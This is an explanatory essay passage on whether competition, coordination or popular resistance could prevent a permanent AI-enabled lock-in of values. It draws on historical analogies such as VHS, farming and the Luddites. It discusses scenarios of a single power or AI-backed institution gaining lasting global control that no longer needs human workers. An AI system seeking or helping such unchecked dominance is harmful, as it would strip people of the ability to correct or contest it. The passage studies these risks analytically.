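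History is most useful for judging whether rivals could end an AI lock-in. Competing technologies ended VHS and helped end British coal power, and foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world government would face no foreign armies. Hanson doubts that one power would gain such control, because he can easily imagine many immortal AI systems competing with one another. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

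In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky writes that technology could remove most of the old sources of change, including death and natural disasters, but is less likely to remove competition between societies. Such competition might still end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, or if the major powers agreed to divide up space.

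In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If, for illustration, each had a 50 per cent chance of arising when the ones before it had not, the chance that none arises would be 12.5 per cent. Assadi gives no estimate, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility that none arises must be very confident about at least one of the three.

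Without any of them, the world could develop in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's example is farming, which spread because farmers could support larger populations and take land from hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were less well fed and had more disease. If technological progress eventually stopped, the practices that competition favoured could last indefinitely, so a world with many rivals could also become locked in without anyone having fixed its values.

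People might also resist before any institution became dominant. Jedlička criticises scenarios in which the public stays passive, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. Their revolt had little lasting effect, so it is weak evidence that resistance would succeed. Resistance would be even less likely to succeed against an institution that no longer needed human workers or soldiers.

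Attempts to prevent lock-in could also cause it. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to protect debate and stop one set of values from taking over, and accepts that this means locking some things in. Hanson thinks a power capable of this would be more likely than competition to freeze values. The Southern railway cartel gives some support to both views, on a small scale. It helped its members make a change that most of them could not make alone, but then kept nearly all the savings for them.
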